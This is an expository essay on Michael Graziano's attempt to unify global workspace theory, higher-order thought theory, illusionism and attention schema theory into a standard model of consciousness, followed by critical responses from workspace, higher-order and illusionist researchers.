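# Michael Graziano's proposed standard model of consciousness

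## The four theories and the problem they address

Michael Graziano's standard model of consciousness is a proposal that four theories, which researchers usually treat as competitors, describe parts of a single mechanism in the brain. The four are global workspace theory, higher-order thought theory, illusionism and Graziano's own attention schema theory (AST). Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, made the proposal with Arvid Guterstam, Branden Bio and Andrew Wilterson in a paper published online in September 2019 and in print in 2020.

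In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) argued that neuroscience and psychology already have a working explanation of consciousness that covers the basics, if not the details. They wrote that few people recognise it, partly because its contributors worked at different times and used different vocabularies, and partly because researchers mistook pieces of it for rival theories. Judging that claim requires knowing what each theory is meant to explain, which is not the same for all of them.

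### The hard problem and the meta-problem

Someone looking at an apple can tell it from a pear, reach for it, say that it is red and remember it later. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers called the problems of explaining abilities like these "easy problems". He guessed that the details would take a century or two of difficult work, but the method is clear enough, since explaining an ability means finding the mechanism that performs it.

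The hard problem is to explain why any of this processing comes with experience. The person looking at the apple also has a sensation of red, and it seems that one could describe every step from the retina to the spoken word "red" without explaining why there is a sensation at all. Chalmers contrasted this with genetics, where someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but still asks what makes it a gene has misunderstood the word "gene". He thought a full account of how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information would still leave a real question about why there is experience.

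Another philosopher, Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, separated two meanings of the word. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a given state. Block admitted that he could not define it without going in a circle and could only point to examples, such as seeing, smelling or being in pain. Access consciousness is availability. The content of a mental state is access-conscious when it is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. (Speech counts for least in Block's definition, because he wanted to leave room for chimpanzees.)

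The two normally occur together, so Block looked for cases where one occurs without the other. He began with blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet reliably guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block imagined a "superblindsighter" who could prompt himself to guess and would then just know about the line, without any visual sensation. This person would have access without experience, but Block knew of no actual case. As an example of experience without access, he described somebody deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. Block thought the person had experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon, though a sceptic could reply that the noise was not conscious until then. He was criticising researchers who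 showed that access does something useful and then credited the usefulness to experience, a mistake that is also possible with every theory below.

More than twenty years after naming the hard problem, Chalmers (2018) asked in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* why people think there is one. People say they cannot see how consciousness could be physical. Saying so is behaviour, so the meta-problem is strictly speaking one of the easy problems. Chalmers required that the answer not mention consciousness, because otherwise explaining why people are puzzled would require explaining consciousness first.

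He also drew a test from it for theories that take consciousness to be real. If a mechanism is the basis of consciousness, it would be very strange for it to play little part in producing people's judgments that they are conscious. A theory therefore has to show how its proposed mechanism helps produce those judgments. This matters a good deal for Graziano, whose theory is mainly an account of why people make them.

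### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars published global workspace theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues later developed a version in terms of neurons. Baars described the mind as many specialised processors that work unconsciously and share a kind of blackboard. All of them can read whatever is written on it.

Light from the apple sets off activity in visual areas at the back of the brain. The resulting signals compete with signals about everything else in view, and attention strengthens them. If they cross a threshold, they "ignite", meaning that they come to dominate networks spanning the parietal and prefrontal cortex. Activity in the frontal areas then helps to keep the visual activity going until something else wins the competition. Speech systems can now name the apple, motor systems can guide a hand to it and memory systems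 can store the moment. On this theory, that is what it means to be conscious of the apple. Block pointed out in *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness* (2009) that nothing in the theory depends on the chemistry of neurons. A silicon computer could have a workspace too.

This is hard to fault in outline as an account of access consciousness, but critics doubt that it explains anything more. Chalmers granted that Baars had a promising theory of how information becomes available and reportable, but asked why global availability should give rise to experience. Graziano and his co-authors have a narrower complaint. They argue that a workspace explains how a person can report that the apple is red and round, but that in its simplest form it does not explain why the person also claims to have a subjective experience of the apple.

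### Higher-order thought theory

The philosophers David Rosenthal and Rocco Gennaro, among others, hold that a representation of the apple in the visual system, however strong, is never enough by itself for conscious experience. They start from the commonsense idea that a person who is in no way aware of seeing red is not consciously seeing red. Brown, Lau and LeDoux present this idea, usually called the transitivity principle, in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* (2019). On this view, the brain must also represent itself as seeing the apple, with a thought like "I am seeing a red apple". Graziano and colleagues point out that someone who claims to be aware of an apple is conveying more than someone who says only that an apple is there.

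Most proponents of the theory use "thought" to mean a higher-order state that arises automatically, not deliberate introspection. This state is usually unconscious itself, and becoming aware of it would require another state about it. Many proponents expect the prefrontal cortex to be important, but Brown and colleagues stress that the theory is about what consciousness requires, not about one brain region.

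Brown and colleagues also explain why they do not regard the workspace theory as a version of their own. Broadcasting spreads essentially the same signal to more places, while higher-order representation produces a new signal about the first. As evidence that the difference matters, they describe people who hold a few abstract shapes in mind for some seconds, some with vivid imagery and some with none. Both groups tend to do the task well. The information is globally available in both, so availability alone does not seem to account for the difference in experience. They concede that such cases do not prove the workspace theory wrong.

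Critics on the other side find the theory too intellectual, but Block has a more basic objection. The theory combines a representation of red, a thought, and the thought's being about the representation. Each of these can exist without consciousness, so Block asks why combining them should produce it. To illustrate the problem, he made up a parody theory in which thoughts about thoughts about thoughts are conscious whenever the number of layers is prime. Anyone who held it would have to explain why prime numbers matter, a puzzle created entirely by the theory. He thinks higher-order theorists have created a similar puzzle for themselves, and workspace theorists another.

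Chalmers, borrowing a point from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, notes that a simple higher-order thought does not obviously explain why people report their states as conscious, because such a report would seem to require a thought about the higher-order thought. It also does not obviously explain why people find those states puzzling. Graziano objects that the theory's proponents have not agreed on what the higher-order information consists of, what it is for or where the brain assembles it.

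### Illusionism

Block observed that workspace and higher-order theorists have no real way to accommodate the gap between brain and experience, and so have to explain away the impression that there is one. Illusionists, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish, make this their aim. When someone looks at an apple, the visual system registers it and the rest of the brain reacts. Looking inward, the person seems to find something more, a private felt redness that no physical description captures. Illusionists hold that nothing in the person has that quality. They think introspection misrepresents what the brain is doing, and that the hard problem is a demand to explain something that does not exist. They think we still need to explain why it seems to exist. Frankish calls this the illusion problem, and Chalmers describes it as the meta-problem with the added assumption that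 consciousness is an illusion.

Dennett complained that people misread his illusionism as self-refuting, since an illusion needs someone to have it and would presumably be a conscious illusion. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, answered critics who found the reality of experience too obvious to question. He replied that the thing people call conscious experience needs explaining, but that it is an open question whether it involves real felt qualities or only the illusion of them. Illusionists share the critics' strong intuition, but think it wiser not to rely on it while the neuroscience of consciousness is still so rudimentary.

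In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel aims for a definition that illusionists can accept. He defines phenomenal consciousness by example. Sensory experiences, vivid emotions and dreams have it, while the release of growth hormone and a standing intention do not. The definition doesn't assume a non-physical mind or infallible introspection, and he thinks that even philosophers who reject those ideas should accept that phenomenal consciousness exists. Chalmers has some sympathy for illusionism and says he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist. But he believes that consciousness is real and that explaining people's judgments about it will not remove the problem.

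Illusionism describes the kind of explanation researchers should look for, but it doesn't identify the process in the brain that makes experience seem as it does. Graziano proposes one, though he objects in *Understanding consciousness* (2021) that the word "illusionism" gives the impression that nobody is home.

### Attention schema theory

Graziano and the neuroscientist Sabine Kastner first proposed AST in 2011. The theory is easiest to explain by starting with the body. People with their eyes closed can say where their right arm is, how it is bent and roughly how big it is, but not how its muscles attach to the bones or which proteins are stiffening them at that moment. In a handbook chapter on the theory, Graziano concludes that they are reporting on the body schema, the brain's simplified model of the body, rather than on the arm itself.

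The main use of such a model is control. Engineers have long known that a controller works better if it contains a model of the thing it controls, and the brain seems to work the same way. When prism glasses shift the apparent position of a target, people miss it at first but reach accurately again within a few trials. The standard interpretation is that the brain has revised its model of the arm. Many people who have lost a limb can still report the state of a phantom limb, which apparently exists only as a model. Conversely, some patients with damage to the parietal lobe feel no ownership of an intact limb.

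AST applies this pattern to attention. Graziano uses "attention" to mean a mechanical process in which signals in the brain compete by inhibiting one another. The winners are processed more deeply and influence action and memory more than the losers. The brain has to control this complicated, constantly changing process, so Graziano proposes that the brain builds a model of it, called the attention schema. The model doesn't need to include neurons and synapses, so it depicts attention much more simply, as a mind taking hold of a thing.

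On this theory, a person who claims to be aware of an apple is drawing on two models. The first describes the apple as round, red and in a certain place. The second describes the person's attention to the apple, but because it leaves out every physical detail, it describes a grasp of the apple that has no physical substance. People report this as subjective experience. They cannot discover the mistake by looking inward, because the brain can consult only its own information. In Graziano's example, if someone altered all the information in your brain, including your memories, your body schema and your sense of what is certain, to fit the proposition that you are an iguana, you would take it as fact that you are one.

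The original proposal came out of work on how people understand one another. According to the scoping review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* (2021), Graziano and Kastner held that the same machinery computes other people's awareness and one's own. In an example from the standard-model paper, Abel treats Bill as aware of something because this is a handy summary of Bill's attention that helps Abel predict what Bill will do. Abel then applies the same kind of summary to himself.

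Graziano argues that AST's rivals suffer from a "metaphysical gap" because they describe a physical mechanism and then assert that awareness happens. AST explains only how a machine comes to claim that it is aware and to take that claim as true, and no step in this explanation is mysterious in principle. Those who think that experience is real will answer that he has closed the gap by declining to explain experience itself. Chalmers raises a problem even for illusionists. People have models of many of their mental states, including their beliefs, but representing one's own belief that Canberra is in Australia does not usually produce any sense of mystery. Missing detail in the model of attention cannot fully explain the difference, because a person's model of that belief presumably leaves out the neurons too. Something else about the model of attention must explain it.

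Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is as prominent as any of the four theories but is not among them. It identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system integrates information, which it defines mathematically. Graziano had looked for connections between it and AST in his handbook chapter, but the standard-model paper leaves it out. He later objected that it treats the feeling of consciousness as irreducible, but that can hardly be the reason for the omission, since he makes the same charge against the workspace and higher-order theories. Chalmers's test gives a better reason. By the theory's own mathematics, any highly integrated system could have a simulated counterpart that has no integration but behaves identically and makes the same claims about its consciousness. Integration therefore seems unnecessary to explain why people make those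 claims, which is what Graziano most wants to explain.

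## How Graziano joins the four theories

### i-consciousness and m-consciousness

Graziano and colleagues begin by distinguishing two meanings of "consciousness". They use "i-consciousness", with "i" for information, for the physical process in which the brain selects some information, strengthens it and makes it available to systems such as speech and memory. They use "m-consciousness", with "m" for mysterious, for the extra inner experience that people believe they have along with that information. They regard global workspace theory as the most widely accepted account of i-consciousness. Like the illusionists, they want to explain why people believe in m-consciousness, not how the brain produces it.

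The terms i-consciousness and m-consciousness resemble Block's access and phenomenal consciousness, and several commentators matched the two pairs. In his reply, *Consciousness and the attention schema*, Graziano (2020) conceded that he should have compared them more explicitly. He uses i-consciousness for attention and the broadcasting that results from it, while some people include a wider range of processes in access consciousness. His m-consciousness is close to phenomenal consciousness, but he defines it as the brain's imperfect picture of i-consciousness. Block's term leaves open what experience is, whereas accepting Graziano's definition means accepting a good part of his theory.

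To explain how the two are related, Graziano and colleagues use the example of a map. A map shows a city as flat and made of coloured lines. No such city exists, but the map is still useful, and a traveller who threw it out for being inaccurate might get lost. The example involves a real city, a sheet of paper and the flat city that the paper depicts. The real city corresponds to i-consciousness, the paper to information in the brain, and the flat city to m-consciousness. Only the flat city doesn't exist. (Graziano and colleagues also call m-consciousness a "model", which would make it the paper, and this makes it easy to lose track of what they are denying.)

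Graziano prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion" for the same reason. A caricature distorts its subject, but it has a real subject, and somebody draws it for a purpose.

### A folk theory of the mind

Graziano and colleagues think that belief in m-consciousness is a remnant of a much older set of beliefs. They suggest that people automatically build a simplified model of minds, both their own and other people's, with at least three parts:

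1. A mind holds information by having a subjective experience of it.
2. A mind is like a fluid. It usually stays inside a person but can flow out towards whatever the person attends to.
3. A mind has a kind of energy, which lets it move the body and sometimes act directly on other objects.

They see traces of this model in beliefs about ghosts, telekinesis and the evil eye, in the spirits Odysseus meets in the underworld, and in Franz Mesmer's eighteenth-century theory of animal magnetism.

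Scientists have rejected the fluid and the energy because both ideas are testable. Benjamin Franklin tested Mesmer's theory, the psychologists Edward Titchener and John Coover tested the supposed power of a stare, and none of them found the effect. But the idea that a mind holds information by experiencing it doesn't predict any effect on an outside object, so nobody can debunk it in the same way. Graziano and colleagues think this is why most scientists still accept it. In their view, asking how the brain generates experience is like asking how it generates beams that stream out of the eyes.

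On its own, this is a weak argument against experience. Two parts of a folk theory can be false while the third is true. Scientists also gave up the fluid and the energy because tests for them came out negative, which has not happened with experience. But the history does show that an intuition about minds can be nearly universal and still wrong.

Graziano and colleagues also try to explain why people are so certain of their experience. Someone looking at an apple cannot decide to see a butterfly instead. The brain also tracks whether a representation came from the world or from imagination, which psychologists call source monitoring. This process can fail, as when people are sure of false memories. Graziano and colleagues propose that people cannot switch off the model behind m-consciousness either, and that source monitoring labels it as real. People would then feel certain whether or not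 the model was accurate.

### Three networks and an apple

Graziano and colleagues describe three artificial neural networks to show how a machine could come to claim that it is conscious. Network A receives visual signals, which compete until some of them dominate, much as information competes to enter the global workspace. Network B predicts how attention in network A will behave and helps to control it, but does not represent the visual scene a second time. Network C turns the output of both into speech.

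With only A and C, the machine could report a round, red apple. Network B adds a simplified description of the machine's own attention. Graziano (2019), in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, works out what this description would contain by taking a textbook account of attention and deleting everything the brain doesn't need to know. The remaining description is of something inside me that can take hold of an apple, or of the thought that 2 + 2 = 4, make it vivid, and let me react to it or remember it later.

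A machine that drew on this description would report a subjective experience of the apple. Graziano and colleagues write that the machine "does not experience anything". It claims to have experiences because its information describes it as having them, and the researchers think the same is true of people.

The philosopher François Kammerer asked why, if the attention schema merely leaves out physical details, people insist that consciousness is non-physical. They might instead suppose that it has a weight and a texture that nobody has measured yet. Graziano answers that a tap on the shoulder has no taste, yet the brain's model of the tap presumably doesn't represent that absence. Taste has no place in that model, and weight has no place in the attention schema. This is a reasonable explanation of why nobody tries to weigh an experience, but a less convincing one of why experience seems mysterious,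 since nobody is puzzled that a tap on the shoulder has no taste.

In a person, information about the apple first reaches the workspace, as global workspace theory describes. So far this is only i-consciousness. Graziano and colleagues propose that a separate system builds a simplified model of the workspace itself. They tentatively identify this system as the network people use to understand other minds. Information from the model also enters the workspace.

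Graziano and his coauthors compare the workspace to a soup pot that receives ingredients cooked in other pots. The ingredients are information about an apple and information about the pot itself, so simplified that it describes the pot as a non-physical essence. Together they give the speech system what it needs to produce the sentence "I have a conscious experience of that apple". In his reply to commentators, Graziano writes that in a similar sentence, "I am aware of X", the attention schema supplies the information behind "am aware of", while other models supply the "I" and the "X".

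Graziano and colleagues argue that the brain computes "being experienced" as one more property of the apple, like its colour or location. Neuroscientists have usually asked where in the brain information about the apple must arrive for experience to occur, but on this account the information doesn't produce a feeling anywhere.

### What each theory supplies

Global workspace theory explains how information about the apple, once in a shared workspace, can influence speech, memory and action. Higher-order thought theory adds that the brain needs information about its own processing to claim that it is aware of the apple. Under illusionism, researchers don't need to find anything that matches this claim exactly. In AST, the higher-order information describes attention, and the brain uses it to control its own attention and predict what other people will do.

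Graziano and colleagues call AST the simplest possible way to unify the workspace and higher-order theories. One theory has a workspace and the other requires a higher-order representation, so they make the workspace the thing represented, which requires no third part. The higher-order representation describes what a workspace does, rather than describing the apple a second time. This description includes the fact that whatever enters the workspace can affect what a person says and does.

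Graziano later added that the attention schema is "higher-order" only in that it is about how the brain handles information. In other respects it is more like perception, because it forms automatically and people can't choose whether to have it.

The four theories fit together only if a model of attention is also a model of the workspace. Graziano and colleagues assume that it is, because they take the workspace to be the highest level of attention. Susan Blackmore (2020), in *But AST really is illusionism*, points out that tying i-consciousness to the workspace in this way rules out the possibility that the schema models something outside the workspace.

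In combining the two theories' mechanisms, Graziano also leaves out a claim that matters to many of their supporters, that a state becomes conscious by entering the workspace or by becoming the object of a higher-order thought. In AST, neither event produces an experience.

### The 2022 argument

In *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, Graziano (2022) makes the case again from two general principles about the brain. This version does not use the workspace. He compares the mind to a bucket of items such as decisions, memories and emotions. He says he wants to explain the bucket, which stands for the property of being experienced at all, which he calls "experienceness".

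Principle 1 is that "information that comes out of a brain must have been in that brain". If a person believes there is an apple on the table, their brain must contain information about an apple. The apple need not be there, because people can hallucinate. Having something is also not enough to make a person believe in it. For example, blood flows through the brain in a complex pattern, but nobody can introspect it, apparently because the brain builds no model of it that thought can use.

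Graziano argues that because people believe they have experience, their brains must contain information that describes it, and that this information is the immediate cause of the belief. He says the most common objection he hears is "I know it because I can feel it right now". He considers this circular because the person objecting is consulting the same information again.

Principle 2 is that the brain's models are never accurate. The visual system represents white light as bright and nearly free of colour, although Isaac Newton discovered that it is a mixture of colours. Physicists do not have to explain how white light loses its colours. Graziano argues that, similarly, scientists do not have to find anything in the brain with exactly the properties that people find by introspection.

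From these principles he derives a framework with five steps:

1. The brain contains some measurable physical process, which he leaves unidentified and calls "process A".
2. The brain builds a model of process A.
3. The model is a simplification that leaves out physical detail.
4. Information from the model reaches higher cognition, and people believe and say that they have an intangible experience.
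5. Philosophers and scientists mistakenly look for whatever makes that experience emerge from the brain.

Graziano calls this the "2+2 approach" and claims, too strongly, that it is correct if the two principles are true. The principles establish that believing one has an experience is different from having it, and that the belief depends on information in the brain. They also imply that consciousness differs in some way from how it seems. In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), Graziano argues that this would hold even if the brain generated a real feeling, because people could think and talk about the feeling only through an imperfect model. This is a problem for anyone who treats introspection as a reliable guide to what consciousness is like. But principle 2 is a generalisation from the models scientists have checked so far, so it is less certain than arithmetic.

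The first step of the framework also needs the premise that the model represents something physically real, because a brain can contain information about something that doesn't exist. Graziano (2022) introduces this premise as a supposition ("Now suppose") in *Consciousness is already solved*, a short comment on integrated information theory. In 2024 he discussed the alternative, which he calls hard illusionism, and judged it unlikely because he doubts that evolution would make nearly every human brain spend energy on a model of nothing. His argument is plausible, but it relies on evolution and does not follow from the two principles.

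The last step needs even more support, because an inaccurate model can still represent something that exists. The brain simplifies the colour of an apple, but the apple exists. Introspection could likewise be wrong about the details of experience but right that experience exists. The fact that the belief comes from information doesn't support the step either, since information about an apple usually comes from an apple, and information about experience might come from experience.

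In the 2024 paper, Graziano answers that a feeling would have to act physically on neurons to leave information about itself, and that nobody has found a mechanism for this. This argument works well against theories that treat the feeling as something beyond the brain's activity, but not against the view that an experience simply is a brain process, because brain processes act on neurons all the time.

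### AST as one version of the framework

The framework leaves open what process A is, which parts of the brain are involved, what use the model has and which species have one. A specific theory has to specify these, and a person could accept the framework and reject AST. Graziano proposes that process A is attention, mainly because people are nearly always aware of what they attend to and unaware of what they do not.

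Graziano says that AST covers both general beliefs, such as belief in a soul, and what happens from moment to moment, though people often misread it as a theory about only the beliefs. While someone attends to an apple, the brain represents its roundness, its redness and its "experienceness" together. If the person's attention moves elsewhere, the visual information weakens and the experienceness disappears. When attention returns, the brain rebuilds the whole model.

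Graziano lists five things that an attention schema can explain:

- how people direct their attention so skilfully
- how they intuitively attribute attentive minds to others
- why they claim to have a subjective experience of some things and not others, with the selection changing from moment to moment
- roughly how consciousness evolved, and which animals may have some form of it
- how engineers might build machines that believe and say they are conscious on the same principles as people, and that gain the same practical benefit

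On machines he adds only that many people may be uneasy about the prospect, but that it is probably inevitable.

He also lists three things it cannot explain. It does not explain how people make decisions, have emotions or remember the past, only why they sometimes say these came with an experience. It does not explain creativity. It also does not explain how a feeling itself emerges from the brain, because Graziano does not think one does. He compares looking for such a feeling to seeing a police sketch of a suspect and searching for a flat man made of graphite.

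His account of evolution, which he labels speculative, starts with competition between nerve signals, which almost certainly began to evolve with the first nervous systems at least 600 million years ago. The first vertebrates probably added eye movements controlled by a brain area called the optic tectum. Later, the vertebrate forebrain developed a form of attention that an animal can direct internally, without moving its eyes, and he thinks an attention schema developed to help control it. Many mammals, birds and reptiles probably have both to some degree. Octopuses may have evolved something similar independently, but the evidence is unclear.

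The ability to model others' attention came later, in at least some mammals and birds, especially primates and crows. Human ancestors then acquired language, which let them form beliefs about these models and discuss them. Eventually philosophers used language to argue that consciousness is an unsolvable mystery.

Dennett suggested that only humans, not animals such as dogs, need an attention schema. Graziano replied that any animal able to direct its own attention must have one, though it may be unable to reflect on it. His argument relies on an analogy with engineering. Early in the 2022 paper he says that a controller "benefits from" a model of what it controls, but by the end he says that good control of attention is possible only with one. His claim about other animals depends on the second, stronger statement.

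### From reconciliation to "mysticism"

Graziano seems to offer an alliance in the 2020 paper, but he is much less friendly in the 2022 paper. There he calls a theory mystical if it presupposes the kind of experience that the hard problem describes, and he says that almost every theory confuses having consciousness with believing that one has it. He does not say which theories fall into which group, and he even cites the higher-order theorists Rosenthal and Gennaro among those whose arguments partly overlap with his.

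His essay *Understanding consciousness*, published between the two, shows how he can hold both positions. He calls the workspace and higher-order theories disguised forms of dualism, but says AST need not contradict them, since they may be right about everything except the last step, from mechanism to feeling.

In *Demystifying Consciousness and Non-cognitive Theories of Consciousness*, the philosopher Tony Cheng objects that Graziano has misidentified his opponents. A person can think that experience resists explanation in terms of what the brain does without believing it is non-physical. Cheng's example is Block, who holds that people experience more than they attend to. That view is incompatible with AST but not mystical.

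Graziano also suggested in 2022 that his general approach may not be a minority view among scientists. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* gives some idea of its support. Asked which theories of consciousness they found most promising, 16% of respondents chose AST and 14% chose illusionism, compared with 39% for global workspace theory and 22% for higher-order theories. Graziano would come near a majority only by counting as supporters many of the higher-order theorists, some of whom reject AST because they think experience is real.

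By 2024 Graziano was calling the simplest form of global workspace theory a "magical mind theory". To fix it, he added a model of the workspace to the workspace, and he concluded that the revised theory and AST were versions of the same theory. He did much the same with integrated information theory, though he admitted that its proponents would probably reject his version because it removes the part that makes the theory intuitively comfortable.

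## How researchers from the other theories responded

The journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology* printed the 2020 paper with fourteen commentaries and a reply by Graziano. He said seven of the commentaries supported or extended his argument, including three from the illusionists Susan Blackmore, Dennett and Frankish. Although his proposal was meant to reconcile the theories, none of the seven came from a higher-order theorist. He listed all three higher-order commentaries among those objecting that AST explains why people think they are conscious but not how they come to be conscious.

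### Workspace theorists

Dehaene, who helped to develop the neuronal version of the workspace theory, replied with two colleagues in *Hierarchical architecture of conscious processing and subjective experience* (Panagiotaropoulos, Wang and Dehaene, 2020). They accepted much of the proposal and agreed that a full account needs two levels of processing, which they call C1, where the workspace makes information globally available, and C2, where the brain monitors itself. They also thought a simplified self-model might well explain why people believe in qualia, the supposed private qualities of experience, and that it could mislead philosophers as easily as anyone else.

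They objected that Graziano makes the self-model sound worse than it is. A model that guides decisions has to be right most of the time, and the brain has a lifetime in which to correct it. They gave three examples:

- People know about their own errors. The brain compares the action a person intended with the one under way, and can predict a mistake before it happens.
- People can estimate their reaction time on a single trial. They do miss one thing. When two tasks overlap, the second has to wait until the workspace is free, and people don't notice the wait.
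- People can report how often their attention moved while they searched a display. Their reports tracked how long the search took, even after the researchers allowed for the number of items on the screen.

These examples weaken AST less than they might seem to, because they concern when something happened, how often, or whether it went wrong, and a model can be accurate about all of that while leaving out the neurons. Graziano makes a similar point about the arm schema, which usually tracks the arm closely. But the examples do make it harder to argue from the general inaccuracy of the brain's models, so Graziano has to show that experience is one of the things the self-model gets wrong.

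Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues also asked why Graziano limits the self-model to attention, since people monitor their errors, strategies and bodies too. Frankish, Thomas Metzinger and Wolfgang Prinz raised similar questions. Graziano agreed that the brain must model many aspects of itself. He compared AST to a theory of the spark plugs in a car, which is compatible with the engine having other parts.

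A less obvious disagreement concerns experience itself. Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues first wrote that the contents of the workspace simply are what people experience, but later considered that experience might result from the brain's model of the workspace. Only the second idea is close to Graziano's, though he would say that the model produces a belief in experience.

### Higher-order theorists

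In *Competing models of consciousness*, Rosenthal (2020) rejected the reconciliation and argued that the theories are rivals in important ways. He did not think that i-consciousness was a kind of consciousness, because the brain can do all the processing involved without the person being conscious of anything. He also argued that consciousness and global availability do not always occur together. People consciously see things at the edge of their vision and hear background noise, though little of this is available across the brain, and unconscious thoughts and desires sometimes have widespread effects. Rosenthal added that even a perfect overlap would not make global availability a way of being conscious. This objection applies as much to global workspace theory as to Graziano's proposal, which had tried to reconcile that theory with Rosenthal's own.

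Graziano answered with the example of someone who has lived for years in a house with a picture of that house on the wall, and has never noticed what the picture shows. He uses the word "consciousness" for both the house and the picture because AST's central claim is that one represents the other. He also replied to the point about peripheral vision, saying that people can attend to something without looking directly at it. Without some of this covert attention, an object at the edge of vision is likely to disappear from awareness. But Rosenthal's example was about global availability, so this answer works only if objects that receive a little attention also reach the workspace.

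Graziano said that Gennaro's *Some questions about the attention schema theory* made the same mistake about peripheral vision. He also listed Gennaro among several commentators who asked whether an attention schema is really a higher-order thought.

The most detailed objections came from Brown and LeDoux (2020), who have their own version of the higher-order theory. In *Higher-Order Memory Schema and Consciousness Experience*, they argued that Graziano had made a basic error by treating subjective experience as non-physical by definition. They said that dualism is a further claim about experience, and that most consciousness researchers don't make it. Most instead assume that experience exists and look for the brain mechanisms that explain it. Graziano and his co-authors had insisted that "someone is home". Brown and LeDoux replied that if so, there is subjective experience, and AST should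 count as a theory of it.

Brown and LeDoux also thought Graziano had misdescribed their higher-order theory in two ways. First, higher-order theorists want to explain experience, which they take to be real and physical, and not merely why people say they have it. Second, the theory says the brain becomes aware of a mental state by representing that state again, but Graziano and his colleagues had said that the attention schema does not represent the visual stimulus a second time. Brown and LeDoux concluded that a rough sketch of what the workspace is doing is not the kind of awareness their theory requires.

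Brown and LeDoux had said that higher-order awareness is automatic and effortless. Graziano replied that the attention schema is higher-order in what it describes but as automatic as perception, which does not separate his view from theirs. He had a better answer to the complaint that a model of attention does not explain what an experience is like. He said that the brain's other models supply the content.

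Brown and LeDoux proposed their own way to combine the theories, based on memory. They suggested that people have unconscious memory schemas, templates that the brain fills in to fit the current situation. Attention might assemble these schemas and then select what the person becomes aware of. On this account, the workspace theory and AST explain how the brain assembles and maintains its lower-order states, while the higher-order theory explains experience. Graziano instead uses AST to explain experience and fits the higher-order theory's mechanism into it. *Illusionism Big and Small* describes AST as an "illusionized" higher-order theory, in which the higher-order representation makes a person claim to have an experience but does not produce one.

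### Illusionists

Dennett (2020), in *On track to a standard model*, called the proposal "basically right" and offered what he regarded as friendly amendments. He thought that people, especially reflective people, think they have m-consciousness, and that it is misleading to say their brains think so. In his view, a dog's attention works in much the same way as a person's, but dogs never discuss what is going on in their heads, so they don't form a theory about it. A dog has no belief about whether there is something it is like to be a dog.

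Dennett also held that introspection is partly a social skill. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes a passage in which Dennett says that people aren't born knowing how to talk about their experiences or direct their attention to them, and that learning to do so gives them new ways to control their attention.

Graziano, who thinks dogs have an attention schema too, suggested that he and Dennett were talking about different levels, since human beliefs about the mind could be cultural elaborations of a model that many animals share. That would settle the question about dogs, but if people learn to introspect from one another, some of what they say about experience may come from culture and not from an automatic model of attention. Graziano would then need a way to distinguish the two sources.

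Blackmore also welcomed the theory, but wished that Graziano and his colleagues had called it illusionism. In *But AST really is illusionism*, she points out that dictionaries usually define an illusion as something that is not what it seems, which is how Graziano and his colleagues describe m-consciousness. Graziano had admitted in a 2019 book that AST was a kind of illusionism, but warned that the label could kill a theory. Blackmore sympathised, having spent decades explaining the word, but thought that scientists should not give way to people's intuitions.

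Blackmore also asked why i-consciousness should count as consciousness, and suspected that it was called that because of its link with global workspace theory. People can take that theory to mean either that information somehow becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, with no explanation of how, or that being conscious is just being widely available. Blackmore thought the first reading might be more common. Calling the contents of the workspace conscious encourages that reading, because readers will imagine that the apple was already a conscious experience before the brain modelled anything. She knew that Graziano and his colleagues did not mean this.

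In his reply, Graziano said he did not mind if people called AST illusionist, but he still preferred "caricature". Four years later, responding to the reviewers of his 2024 article, whose reports the journal published with it, he wrote, "I'm finally giving in and accepting the word illusion!" He was still worried about how people would take the word, because in everyday speech, calling a politician's kindness an illusion means that there was no kindness.

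In the 2024 article, Graziano also extends the reconciliation to more theories. He considers six candidates for what lies behind people's claims to be conscious: a non-physical feeling, nothing at all, integrated information, the workspace, attention, and a combination of the last three, which he calls "deep illusionism". Attention determines what reaches the workspace. It also binds an object's features together, so when people do not attend to an object, they stop processing its colour, shape and movement as a single thing. He therefore thinks that attention, the workspace and integration are three descriptions of one process, and he compares rival theorists to the blind men who each feel a different part of an elephant.

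One of the reviewers, Michael Pitts, liked the idea but asked how anyone would find such a model in the brain or tell what it was a model of. Graziano replied that his own experiments were attempts to do so. But he said he expected AI research to decide between theories of consciousness, because models are easier to manipulate and measure in artificial systems. Until somebody does that, deep illusionism will be hard to test, since it would fit evidence for any of the three theories it combines.

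### Does explaining the belief explain the experience?

Timothy Lane (2020), in *Somebody is home*, doubted that AST would persuade anyone who takes the hard problem seriously. Attention is a cognitive function, and Chalmers had already classed explaining cognitive functions as an easy problem. Lane also thought Graziano had overlooked the possibility that experience exists in its own right and has nothing in common with auras and spirits.

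Lane wanted to study experience through the self. When some patients with disorders of consciousness hear their own name, activity changes in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The size of the change helps distinguish unresponsive patients from minimally conscious ones and predict who will recover. This is useful in a hospital, but it is weak evidence about experience, because brain damage usually impairs several functions at once and a signal that predicts recovery may reflect any of them.

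Graziano gave a single reply to Lane, the higher-order theorists, and Masciari and Carruthers (2020), in *What explains the “hard” problem of consciousness?* He summarized their shared objection as saying that people really have consciousness, and that AST explains only why they think and say they do. He replied, as he would again in 2022 and 2024, that even if consciousness were real, people's belief in it would rest on an imperfect description.

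Graziano developed this answer with the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger. In *Consciousness explained or described?*, Schurger and Graziano (2022) call it a tautology to say that one knows one has a feeling because one can feel it. Graziano's objection is that people use introspection to show that introspection is reliable. The word "tautology" is inexact, because a tautology cannot be false, and on Graziano's theory the claim to feel something is at least badly distorted.

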